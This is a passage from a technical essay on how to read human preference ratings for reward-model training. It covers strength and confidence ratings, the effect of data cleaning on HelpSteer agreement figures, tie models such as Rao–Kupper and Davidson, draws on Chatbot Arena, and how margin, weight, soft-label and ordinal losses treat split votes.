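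Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't mean annotators always agree on such pairs, because the audit leaves out cases where the remaining annotators disagree. They add that the audit can't distinguish a larger value gap from a larger gap relative to the noise, since nobody observed the true gap or noise scale.

A more basic problem is that Nvidia's data cleaning forces the 100% figures. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. The scale has no zero, so ratings on opposite sides can survive only as −1 and 1. If one annotator disagrees with the other two, all three must have answered "slightly better". The hidden annotator therefore can't disagree when the other two ratings average above 1, whatever the ratings measure.

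The audit's counts match this explanation exactly. Suppose 118 of its 2,467 eligible pairs have one dissenter. Each of these pairs contributes only the dissenter's hidden vote, which is a disagreement, because hiding either of the other annotators leaves two people who disagree. The other 2,349 pairs contribute three agreeing votes each, for a total of 7,165 votes, matching the table. In the low group, 118 disagreements out of 3,236 votes gives 96.35% agreement. So the audit is very weak evidence that strong ratings are more reproducible.

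### What the cleaning removes

The same filter would treat the two example pairs very differently. Suppose three annotators rate each pair according to their raw impressions and answer "slightly better" when they perceive a gap of less than 0.75. For the summaries, most perceived gaps are small, so the filter would keep 87% of the sets of three ratings, even though annotators often disagree about which summary is better.

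On the medical answers the noise scale is 4, so annotators often perceive a large gap in one direction or the other. The filter would keep 28% of the sets. Annotators would be unanimous in 99% of those, and in almost a quarter of the unanimous sets they would all pick the dangerous answer. After filtering, a pair that annotators can't judge would look like one with a clear winner.

The discarded ratings are useful evidence. Two annotators who call opposite answers "much better" can't both think the answers are close in value. They may be making errors, or they may want different things from an answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, which they would exclude. Agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators was 0.49 before cleaning and 0.88 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Teams that want to know why votes split should therefore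 keep the raw ratings, including their signs.

This test depends on annotators reporting their raw impressions. If they discounted unreliable impressions as the Bayesian evaluator does, nearly every rating on both pairs would be "slightly better", so the ratings would not distinguish the pairs.

### The same question three days later

Another way to check a strength rating is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers.

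| Original answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

To relate these figures to choice shares, suppose that someone picks A with probability p each time, independently. They pick the same side twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A 60–40 split gives 52%, hardly better than chance. If all the pairs in a row of the table had the same split, it would be about 71–29 for "slightly better" and 85–15 for "much better". (These are rough figures, because a switch to "about the same" also counts as a change.)

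The difference between the two rows is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because all the answers come from ten people. We can't be confident that stronger preferences were more stable. The researchers still dropped the "slightly better" judgments from the main tests because of their low consistency, which left 291 pairs.

The 12 "much better" answers that participants didn't repeat are harder to explain by closeness in value. If someone perceives a large difference on Monday but not on Thursday, their perception is probably noisy or their taste has changed. A "slightly better" answer that flips is ambiguous, because the replies could also have been close in value all along. It would help to know how many of the 12 became "much better" for the other reply, but the retest results include only which side participants took.

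Asking people the same question again without a strength rating wouldn't distinguish the summaries from the medical answers. If people's errors were independent each time, they would pick the same side twice 52% of the time on both pairs. Repeating the question also wouldn't reveal errors that came from a fixed belief, because people would make the same errors again.

### Does confidence track agreement or accuracy?

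In the Chang and colleagues data, two groups of three annotators each compared 75 pairs of conversations, which allows 450 comparisons between two people's votes. Adding up the published counts gives these results:

| How sure the two annotators were | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Both certain | 137 of 176 (78%) |
| At least one not certain | 167 of 274 (61%) |
| All | 304 of 450 (68%) |

Confidence predicts agreement, but two people who were both certain still disagreed 22% of the time. If each pair has a right answer, one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so at least 11% of these "certain" votes were mistakes. The share is higher if both annotators sometimes made the same mistake. Some of the disagreement may come from taste, since one of the questions was which agent seemed friendlier.

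Showing that confidence tracks accuracy is harder, because someone has to know the right answer. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgments as the standard and set thresholds on the assumption that more confident labelers match the researchers more often. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the subset where they measured this most carefully, so a labeler who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. They also found that lower-confidence labels improved their reward model less than high-confidence ones did, though including them was still better than leaving them out.

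Ma and colleagues report slightly higher average confidence for musicality than for following the prompt, and annotators also agreed more often about musicality (72% compared with 69%). With only two criteria, this is very weak evidence that confidence and agreement rise together. It is also of little use for judging how sure annotators were, because the musicality scale is worded in terms of the quality gap.

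All these results concern comparisons, not certainty about single items such as the snacks in Lee and Coricelli's experiments.

Annotators should be more confident and more likely to agree when the value gap is larger or the noise is smaller, so even a strong link between confidence and agreement wouldn't show which reading of a split is right.

### Asking both questions

It would be better to ask annotators both how sure they are of their choice and how far apart the responses are in quality, whichever one is better. An annotator can then report a large gap without claiming to know which response is better. If the second question instead asked how much better the chosen response is, a Bayesian evaluator would report a smaller gap for the medical answers than for the summaries, as we saw earlier.

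The table shows how the Bayesian evaluator from the first section would answer after an impression one noise scale in favour of A.

| | Credence that A is better | Best estimate of A's advantage | Expected distance, whichever is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 82% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Medical answers | 60% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The usual strength question ranks the pairs in the wrong order, and the reworded one corrects this. However, 0.80 is also the distance this evaluator would expect for any pair before reading it, so their answer for the medical pair reflects what pairs are usually like and gives almost no information about this one. Real annotators may know more, for example by noticing that the two answers give opposite advice about a drug. Even then, the reworded question measures what seems to be at stake, which may differ from the true value gap.

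The two questions have four combinations of answers:

| Distance | Confidence | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Sure | The annotator sees a minor difference |
| Small | Unsure | The options seem close, and the annotator can't rank them |
| Large | Sure | The annotator sees a clear winner |
| Large | Unsure | Much depends on the choice, but the annotator can't tell which is better |

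We expect people who notice that only one summary gives the hearing date to answer "small, sure", and people who overlook it to answer "small, unsure". Either answer is reasonable evidence that the summaries are close in value, because there is little else in them to disagree about.

On the medical answers, an annotator without the relevant knowledge should ideally respond "large, unsure", so that the team knows to find a pharmacist. A pharmacist would respond "large, sure", but so would someone who wrongly trusts the reassuring answer. If several annotators are sure of a large gap but disagree about which answer is better, the team should also look for an expert, or check whether the annotators are applying different standards.

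"Small, unsure" is less helpful for this pair because it could come from an annotator who saw two fluent answers and missed the contradiction. "Small, sure" would be worse, since the annotator would be confidently dismissing a difference that could harm the patient. If annotators don't know a difference exists, no combination of their answers can reveal it.

### Problems with the ratings

People use rating scales differently. In one group in Chang and colleagues, two annotators were both certain on 37 of the 75 pairs, but the third was certain alongside one of them on only 16 pairs and alongside the other on only 22. The third annotator apparently used a stricter standard for certainty. When the two less strict annotators were both certain, they agreed 73% of the time.

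In HelpSteer3, ratings for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings for multilingual prompts cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments than Translated, the vendor for the multilingual data, and that the multilingual prompts may be easier because they come from ShareGPT, an older collection of user conversations.

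Scale AI's annotators rated both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3's coding data, and both datasets draw prompts from ShareGPT. HelpSteer2's ratings cluster near zero, but the coding ratings cluster around "better", so the vendor and prompt source don't explain the difference by themselves. The coding responses may differ more in quality, or annotators may have started using the scale differently.

Teams can reduce these problems by comparing each rating with the same annotator's other ratings, or by setting personal thresholds as Stiennon and colleagues did. Both methods need many ratings from each annotator. HelpSteer3 has about 120,000 retained ratings from more than 6,400 annotators, an average of fewer than 20 each. If an annotator agreed with an expert on 16 of 20 pairs, the standard error of that 80% agreement rate would be about 9 percentage points.

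Overconfidence is harder to correct. An annotator who is wrong because of a false belief has no reason to report doubt. Laboratory participants also reported more confidence when they liked both options, without choosing any more consistently. Even a well-calibrated evaluator will be overconfident about unusually close pairs. The Bayesian evaluator would be 74% sure on average when choosing between the summaries but would pick the better one only 60% of the time, because they don't know that this gap is unusually small.

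The two answers may also be so closely related that the second adds little. Someone who has just clicked "much better" may feel obliged to say they are sure. In the music data, annotators had instructions to judge musicality separately from how well the music followed the prompt. Yet their average confidence about musicality was 3.7 when they preferred the same piece on both criteria and 3.3 when they didn't. Ma and colleagues suggest that the conflicting cases are more ambiguous. Doubt about one question may also have spread to the other.

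If confidence and distance had a correlation of 0.9, one would predict 81% of the variance in the other. The remaining 19% would have to contain all the information that distinguishes uncertainty about which option is better from closeness in value, along with any careless clicks. HelpSteer2 shows that two ratings can be this closely related, but both of its questions were about quality, so the high correlation was a good sign there.

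Before relying on the two questions, a team could test whether annotators distinguish between them. Giving half the annotators the reference sheet on drug interactions should raise their confidence about the medical answers. It should have much less effect on how far apart they rate the answers if they had already noticed the contradiction. If both ratings rise together, annotators probably aren't separating the questions.

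The team also needs pairs whose value gap it can control. Chang and colleagues made such pairs by instructing AI agents to behave well, acceptably or badly. Most annotators preferred the conversation intended to be better in 80% of good–bad pairs, 75% of good–acceptable pairs and 66% of acceptable–bad pairs. Annotators should report a larger distance for good–bad pairs than for the other two kinds, even among those who say they are equally sure.

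Discussion offers another check on pairs that annotators mark "large, unsure". Researchers in the Reddit project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Perhaps they pointed out details their colleagues had missed, in which case much of the initial disagreement was noise. But people also defer to colleagues, so the team should ask each person to write down what changed their mind.

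## Tie votes: models and records

A tie option also gives more information than a bare vote, by letting evaluators press a button when they don't want to name either response as better. In a forced choice, someone who sees no real difference between the two news summaries must still pick one, and that vote looks the same as a confident one. With a tie option, each pair has shares of wins, losses and ties. These sum to one, so the team gets two independent numbers for each pair instead of one. That could be enough to work out both the value gap and the noise scale, depending on why people press the button.

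### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow for ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper thought that a judge can't express a real preference if their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. So they assumed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold α. If d is A's score minus B's, and θ = e^α is the tie parameter, then

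share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)

share of votes for B = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

share of ties = (θ² − 1) × share for A × share for B.

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with α subtracted from the score difference, because A has to win by more than the threshold. There are no ties when θ = 1, and ties become more common as θ increases. When two options have equal scores, the share of ties is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

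Davidson started from a principle of Luce's. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 2, A should get three votes for every two that B gets, however many people declare a tie. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson also wanted the share of ties to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two shares, which leads to

votes for A : votes for B : ties = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : 2ν.

Here ν is the tie parameter, and options with equal scores tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe ν as a measure of how common ties are and note that different applications call for different values.

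Chen and colleagues, who trained language models on ties as well as wins, assumed that evenly matched responses tie half the time. That requires θ = 3 or ν = 1. For options with strengths of 3 and 2, these settings give:

| Model | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties | Votes for A per vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 48.5% | 1.83 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 30.3% | 20.2% | 49.5% | 1.50 |

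The two models differ more when one option is much better. At a score difference of 4, Rao–Kupper predicts 5% ties and Davidson 21%.

These models have the same limitation for our purposes. If all pairs share one tie parameter, the predicted share of ties depends only on the score difference, which is measured in units of noise. Two pairs with the same standardized gap therefore have the same predicted share of ties, so the summaries and the medical answers would still look identical. Telling them apart requires a tie threshold fixed in units of value.

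### When ties separate the two readings

Suppose evaluators declare a tie whenever they perceive a difference of less than 0.5, in the same units as the value gap. With normal errors,

share of votes for A = Φ((value gap − 0.5) / noise scale)

share of votes for B = Φ((−value gap − 0.5) / noise scale).

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal pair (summaries) | 16% | 7% | 77% |
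| Unsure pair (medical answers) | 55% | 35% | 10% |

People comparing the summaries rarely perceive a difference as large as 0.5, so most press "tie". On the medical answers, the errors are so large that evaluators usually perceive a big difference in one direction or the other.

We can also work backwards from the shares. Let a be Φ⁻¹ of A's share and b be Φ⁻¹ of B's share. Adding the two equations eliminates the value gap, and subtracting them eliminates the threshold:

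noise scale = −2 × 0.5 / (a + b)

value gap = noise scale × (a − b) / 2.

For the summaries, the unrounded shares give a = −1 and b = −1.5. The noise scale is therefore 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the value gap is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. For the medical answers, a = 0.125 and b = −0.375, so the noise scale is 1/0.25 = 4 and the value gap is 1.

Like the method that uses a bonus of known value, this works because we know the threshold in units of value. If we don't know the threshold but can assume it is the same for both pairs, we can still conclude that one value gap is ten times the other.

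The method can distinguish the pairs with only 100 votes on each. The 95% confidence interval for the noise scale would run from about 0.34 to 0.49 for the summaries and from about 2.5 to 10 for the medical answers. As with 100 forced choices, it would still be unclear whether A is better.

A Rao–Kupper fit can use the same information if each pair has its own tie parameter. Fitted to the shares above, θ is 8.6 for the summaries and 1.2 for the medical answers, while the score differences are similar, at 0.48 and 0.40. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one tie parameter was not enough to describe votes on chatbots, and proposed a separate one for each pair. Because so many parameters could overfit the data, it also proposed a version with fewer parameters, which builds each pair's tie parameter from contributions by the two chatbots.

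But a high tie parameter for a pair can mean either that the noise is low or that evaluators used a high threshold.

### When unsure evaluators press "tie"

Many people would press "tie" on the medical answers because they don't know which one is right. Suppose evaluators press "tie" whenever the difference they perceive is less than 1.25 times the noise scale. The threshold is still 0.5 for the summaries, but it rises to 5 for the medical answers. Both pairs then get 16% of votes for A, 7% for B and 77% ties. An analyst who assumes a threshold of 0.5 for both pairs would calculate a value gap of 0.1 and a noise scale of 0.4 for each, and conclude that the medical answers are nearly equal.

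The method also fails if the threshold rises less steeply. With a threshold of 2 for the medical answers, A gets 40% of votes, B gets 23%, and 37% are ties. An analyst who assumes a threshold of 0.5 would calculate a noise scale of 1 and a value gap of 0.25. Both are too small by a factor of four, as is the assumed threshold.

Evaluators who allow for their own unreliability can even reverse the result. The Bayesian evaluator from earlier shrinks impressions of the medical answers to a seventeenth of their size. If they press "tie" when their best estimate of the value gap is below 0.5, they need a raw impression of 8.5 to choose a medical answer, so 96% of their votes on that pair are ties, compared with 84% on the summaries. The analyst would conclude that the medical answers are closer in value than the summaries, and easier to judge.

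Rao and Kupper's own argument gives a reason to expect this problem. They introduced the threshold to represent the limits of a judge's perception, not a difference too small to matter. If a judge with poor perception needs a larger difference to name a winner, the threshold should rise with the noise.

A team could check this by giving some annotators the reference sheet on drug interactions. If the sheet cuts their noise scale on the medical answers from 4 to 1, a fixed threshold of 0.5 predicts that ties should rise from 10% to 24%, because these annotators less often perceive a large difference that isn't there. With a threshold of 1.25 noise scales, ties should instead fall from 77% to 59%. The direction of the change would be good but not conclusive evidence about how people use the tie button, because the sheet might also change how large a difference annotators think is worth reporting.

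### Dropping ties or splitting them

Most reward models have no way to represent a tie, so teams usually drop ties or count each one as half a vote for each response. The choice matters a lot for the example pairs, here again with a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Treatment of ties | A's share, summaries | A's share, medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tie option, evaluators follow their impressions | 59.9% | 59.9% |
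| Ties dropped | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Ties counted as half a vote each | 54.6% | 59.8% |

Dropping ties makes A's lead look larger for the summaries than for the medical answers, and splitting ties makes it look smaller. Neither result measures the value gap. Few evaluators notice a difference of 0.5 between the summaries, but those who do tend to agree on its direction.

When Davidson's model is fitted to a single pair, it is closer to dropping ties than to splitting them, because the score difference is the log-odds among the votes that name a winner. When it ranks many options, it can be closer to splitting ties. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if every pair of options is compared equally often, the model ranks the options in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

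### Forcing a choice

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to votes from an interface with no tie option. They assume that votes would follow the Rao–Kupper model if ties were allowed, and that people who would have declared a tie pick each response with equal probability.

Suppose the tie parameter θ is 5, so that equally good responses would tie two-thirds of the time, and the true score difference is 1. With a tie option, the shares would be 35.2% for A, 6.9% for B and 57.9% ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 35.2 + 29.0 = 64.2%. The Bradley–Terry model converts this share into a score difference of ln(0.642/0.358), or about 0.58.

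In general, unlimited data would lead the developer to

fitted difference = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)],

where d is the true difference. The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted difference is too close to zero. Its size can never exceed ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.96 when θ is 5.

| True score difference | Fitted difference (θ = 5) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
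| 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 4.06 |

The fitted differences keep the order of the true differences but not their ratios. For true differences of 1 and 5, the second fitted difference is seven times the first instead of five times. The proportional error is largest for small differences, which are the ones that produce 60–40 splits.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each response gives the same average result as picking at random, so the theorem also applies when developers offer a tie option, split the ties this way, and then fit the Bradley–Terry model.

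Correcting the bias would give a better standardized gap, but it still wouldn't separate the value gap from the noise scale.

The bias also depends largely on the assumption that forced ties split evenly. Someone who feels that two responses are about equal may still lean slightly towards one of them. If everyone follows that lean when they have to choose, A gets 65% of the forced ties in the example instead of 50%. The bias then disappears, because A's total share is 73.1%, which the Bradley–Terry model correctly converts into a difference of 1.

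Some evidence suggests that people lean toward one response even when they vote "tie". HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one response despite giving both the same helpfulness score. But equal scores on a five-point scale aren't the same as a declared tie. To test this directly, researchers could ask annotators who press "tie" to pick a response anyway, and collect enough votes on each pair to see whether the picks split evenly.

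Liu and colleagues couldn't run such a test because they had no human comparisons with ties. They trained reward models on simulated votes with known rewards and found that, on average, a model with ties was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model by 0.02 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The simulation broke ties at random, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't test the assumption about people.

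Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that removes the bias during training. It requires a value for θ, which can't be estimated from forced choices because they contain no ties. They tried 2, 5 and 10 on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and used 5 in later experiments because it predicted held-out votes best.

That value looks high given another of their results. They asked two language models, Llama and Qwen, whether the responses in each pair from the same dataset were equally good. Llama marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). With θ at 5, even pairs whose true scores differ by 4 should tie 8% of the time. Perhaps human annotators would declare more ties than these models, or perhaps the correction improved predictions for some reason other than removing this bias.

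The fourfold difference between Llama and Qwen is also a reason to be cautious about thresholds. Both models were given the same pairs and question, so at least some of the difference must come from their thresholds for treating options as equal or their ability to detect differences.

### Tie buttons in practice

Christiano and colleagues distinguished the two readings unusually clearly in their instructions to contractors. Contractors were to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which a simulated robot balances a pendulum, contractors were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. When the pendulum has fallen in both clips, the contractor can see that neither is better, but when it is off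 screen, one clip may be much better and the contractor has no way to know.

The contractors judging Atari games also had instructions to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This probably saved some usable comparisons, but it may have moved some doubtful votes into the other categories.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip, as the researchers did, trains the reward model towards giving both clips the same reward. Leaving out the "can't tell" comparisons makes sense if the aim is to avoid training on guesses. For a pair like the medical answers, though, a team should keep a record of those comparisons, because they show where it needs a pharmacist.

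Later interfaces often combine "equally good" and "can't tell" into one answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Users who can't decide may continue the conversation until they find a winner. Those who are still "unsure" can press "tie" or "both are bad". The second button gives researchers some information about the quality of the replies, but neither is specifically for a user who can't judge them. Someone who suspects that one of two medical answers is dangerous, but doesn't know which, would probably press "tie".

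The same ambiguity appears in the analysis of votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) first defines a tie as a judgment that both responses are equally good, but later says that a tie vote typically represents "annotator uncertainty or indifference". Its method estimates how often each annotator presses "tie" when one response is better, so it can correct for annotators who habitually avoid choosing. But it assumes that an annotator does this equally often for all pairs with the same true label, however hard they are to judge. So it can't show whether an annotator pressed "tie" on the medical answers because they seemed equal or because the annotator couldn't judge them.

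The method leaves out pairs that it infers to be ties. For the remaining pairs, it ignores tie votes when measuring annotator agreement, so three votes for A and two ties count as full consensus. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that a neutral vote shouldn't count as active disagreement. But if the two ties came from people who couldn't judge the responses, treating the vote as full consensus overstates how reliable the label is.

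Some protocols from 2026 again separate ties from "cannot judge" answers, at least partly. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used human judgments to check the automatic scoring of a reasoning test. Annotators compared two responses and could choose A, B, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge". Across 1,500 comparisons, 36.5% of votes were ties and 8.3% were "both bad / cannot judge".

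The last label, "both bad / cannot judge", covers two different situations. An annotator may know that both answers to an arithmetic problem are wrong, and may think they are equally bad, or may be unable to follow either answer and so have no judgment to give. The annotators in this project had the correct answer in front of them, so we might expect most of these votes to mean "both bad", but we can't tell from the label. The researchers counted both "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side, so the final scores don't distinguish any of these cases. This may be harmless for checking a ranking, but a team that wants to interpret an even split should keep the labels separate.

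### Draws between chatbots

Websites like Chatbot Arena produce large numbers of ties, which researchers call draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this practice on three sets of votes:

| Dataset | Votes | Systems compared |
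|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 106,000 | 55 text-only language models |
| SearchArena | 24,000 | 13 systems that search for information |
| VisionArena | 30,000 | 17 models that can read images |

Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the ratings at that point, and then updated the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once with the normal updates and once without updating after draws.

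Ignoring draws made the predictions slightly better in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the predictions still included draws. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for matching players on Xbox Live, to 3% for Elo. Accuracy was still low. For example, the Bradley–Terry system's accuracy on SearchArena rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data.

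Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 LMArena queries for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5, to see what draws depend on. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, about 48% and 47% would be draws for these queries. Most other ratings made no statistically significant difference, though the most subjective queries had fewer draws.

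Draws were about equally common at almost all differences between the chatbots' ratings. They were only slightly rarer in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, where the risk ratios were between 0.89 and 0.96.

The Rao–Kupper model predicts something similar to this last result for chatbots that aren't far apart. Suppose evenly matched chatbots draw 35% of the time. If one chatbot is better and wins 63% of the votes that name a winner, the model predicts that draws fall only to 34%. If it wins 80% of those votes, they fall to 28%. Many match-ups in LMArena were probably fairly close, since the Bradley–Terry ratings predicted the winner correctly only about 61% of the time when draws were excluded. The nearly flat relationship is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people declare a tie when they perceive a small difference.

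Two chatbots can also give equally good responses without being equally good overall. If a user asks how many minutes there are in three hours, a strong chatbot and a weak one should both answer 180. A draw is then an accurate judgment of the responses but poor evidence about the chatbots, whose ratings depend on how they do across all kinds of queries. Tang and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results and recommend that rating systems take the query into account. Their results are a reason to doubt that a draw means the chatbots are equal, but not that it means the responses are equal in value to the user.

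The results favour near-equality as the reason for many draws on easy and factual queries. If most draws came from voters who couldn't judge the responses, we might expect more draws on difficult queries, but Tang and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. However, GPT-4.1 rated how hard the queries were, not how hard the responses were to compare. A pharmacist or a good chatbot could easily answer the lithium question, for example, but most users couldn't tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. Harder queries may also produce larger differences between responses, which would reduce draws and could hide an increase from unsure voters.

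## Training experiments and the reading of reward gaps

To train a reward model on ratings such as "slightly better", developers have to convert them into numbers, and the right numbers depend on what the ratings measure. Developers have tried at least four conversions.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the annotators' answers. Let d be the reward gap in favour of the response the annotator chose, and let L(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), the vote share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for that response. Without a strength rating, the loss for one vote is −ln L(d).

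| Method | Loss for one vote | What the rating supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −ln L(d − m) | m, the amount by which the chosen response should win |
| Soft label | −p ln L(d) − (1 − p) ln L(−d) | p, the probability that the chosen response is better |
| Weight | −w ln L(d) | w, how much the vote counts |
| Ordinal regression | −ln [L(u − d) − L(l − d)] | l and u, the boundaries between which the perceived gap fell |

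A team that uses margins treats "slightly better" as a small gap in value between the two responses. A team that uses soft labels treats it as a probability of, say, 70% that the preferred response is better, which leaves a substantial chance that the annotator chose the worse one. Weighting makes a "slightly better" vote count less than a "much better" vote, without assuming anything about the gap or the probability. In ordinal regression, the rating means that the annotator perceived a gap within a certain interval, and training estimates the interval's boundaries together with the rewards.

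Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, developed the ordinal version for reward models. They object that the other three methods have no model of how people arrive at a rating, so developers have to choose the margins, probabilities or weights by hand.

### What each loss does to one pair

If a single annotator has called A slightly better, training can always reduce the plain loss by widening the reward gap, and adding a margin or a weight doesn't change this. With a soft label of 70%, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With ordinal regression and boundaries at 0 and 1, it is lowest at 0.5, the middle of the interval.

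When 100 votes split 60–40, each of the five losses is lowest at a finite reward gap. The table uses a margin and weight of 1 and a soft label of 70% for "slightly better", and a margin and weight of 3 and a soft label of 95% for "much better". For ordinal regression, "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0 to 1, and "much better" covers gaps above 2.

| Loss | All 100 say "slightly better" | All 100 say "much better" | 60 say A is slightly better, 40 say B is much better |
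|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 2.32 | 0.40 |
| Soft label | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Weight | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.10 | 1.40 | −0.72 |

Margins widen the gap because a gap near zero leaves a large loss on every vote, whichever response the vote favours. The 60 votes for A then outweigh the 40 against it until A's reward is well ahead. In the second column, annotators report strong preferences in opposite directions, as they might about the medical answers if they reported their raw impressions. The margin loss gives that pair a gap of 2.32, which predicts that 91% of votes will go to A.

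Weights make no difference to a single pair when all its ratings are equally strong. They matter when a network learns from many pairs, because the "much better" votes have three times the influence. They also matter in the last column, where 40 votes with a weight of 3 outweigh 60 votes with a weight of 1. The margin loss still favours A there, while the soft labels and ordinal regression favour B.

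Ordinal regression also gives a large gap in the second column. The top rating has no upper boundary, so its loss is the same as a margin loss with a learned margin. A high noise scale would explain those votes much better than a large gap would, but this model uses one noise scale for every pair.

That limitation isn't inherent in the ratings. If annotators say "slightly better" whenever they perceive a gap below 0.75, as in the earlier filtering example, they will use that label in 93% of votes on the summaries and 14% on the medical answers. A model with boundaries fixed in units of value could therefore estimate each pair's noise, as it could from ties. Khorasani and colleagues describe such a model, with shared boundaries and a separate noise scale for each prompt, but don't fit it. They point out that if the boundaries could also vary freely by prompt, the boundaries would absorb the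 differences in noise.

### Margins and weights in practice

Meta tested two sets of margins when it trained the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons on which the model agreed with the annotator.

| Annotator's label | No margin | Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
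| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The overall improvement was about half a percentage point, and most of it came from pairs that annotators considered easy. Margins also pushed the scores towards the extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. The calculation for a single pair shows one way this can happen without any change in the votes. Meta's researchers warned that more extreme scores could affect later reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

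With a margin of 0, the label "negligibly better / unsure" counts as near-equality even when the annotator meant "unsure". Annotators used the label more often as Meta's chat models improved, and Meta attributed this to the two responses being equally good. But better-written responses can also be harder to judge, especially if their remaining errors are subtle.

Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss and compared it with the alternatives on HelpSteer2. They scored the models on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. Some models started from a general language model and others from one already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

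| Loss | From a general model | From a helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weights scored higher both times, but only by about a point. The models in the first column tied at 91.5, although the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The experiment also provides little evidence about pairs with split votes, because Wang and colleagues had removed the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero.

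### Ordinal regression and ties

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging their results over these six combinations gives the following accuracies, in percent. RM-Bench is a second test of whether a model ranks pairs correctly.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
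| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 |

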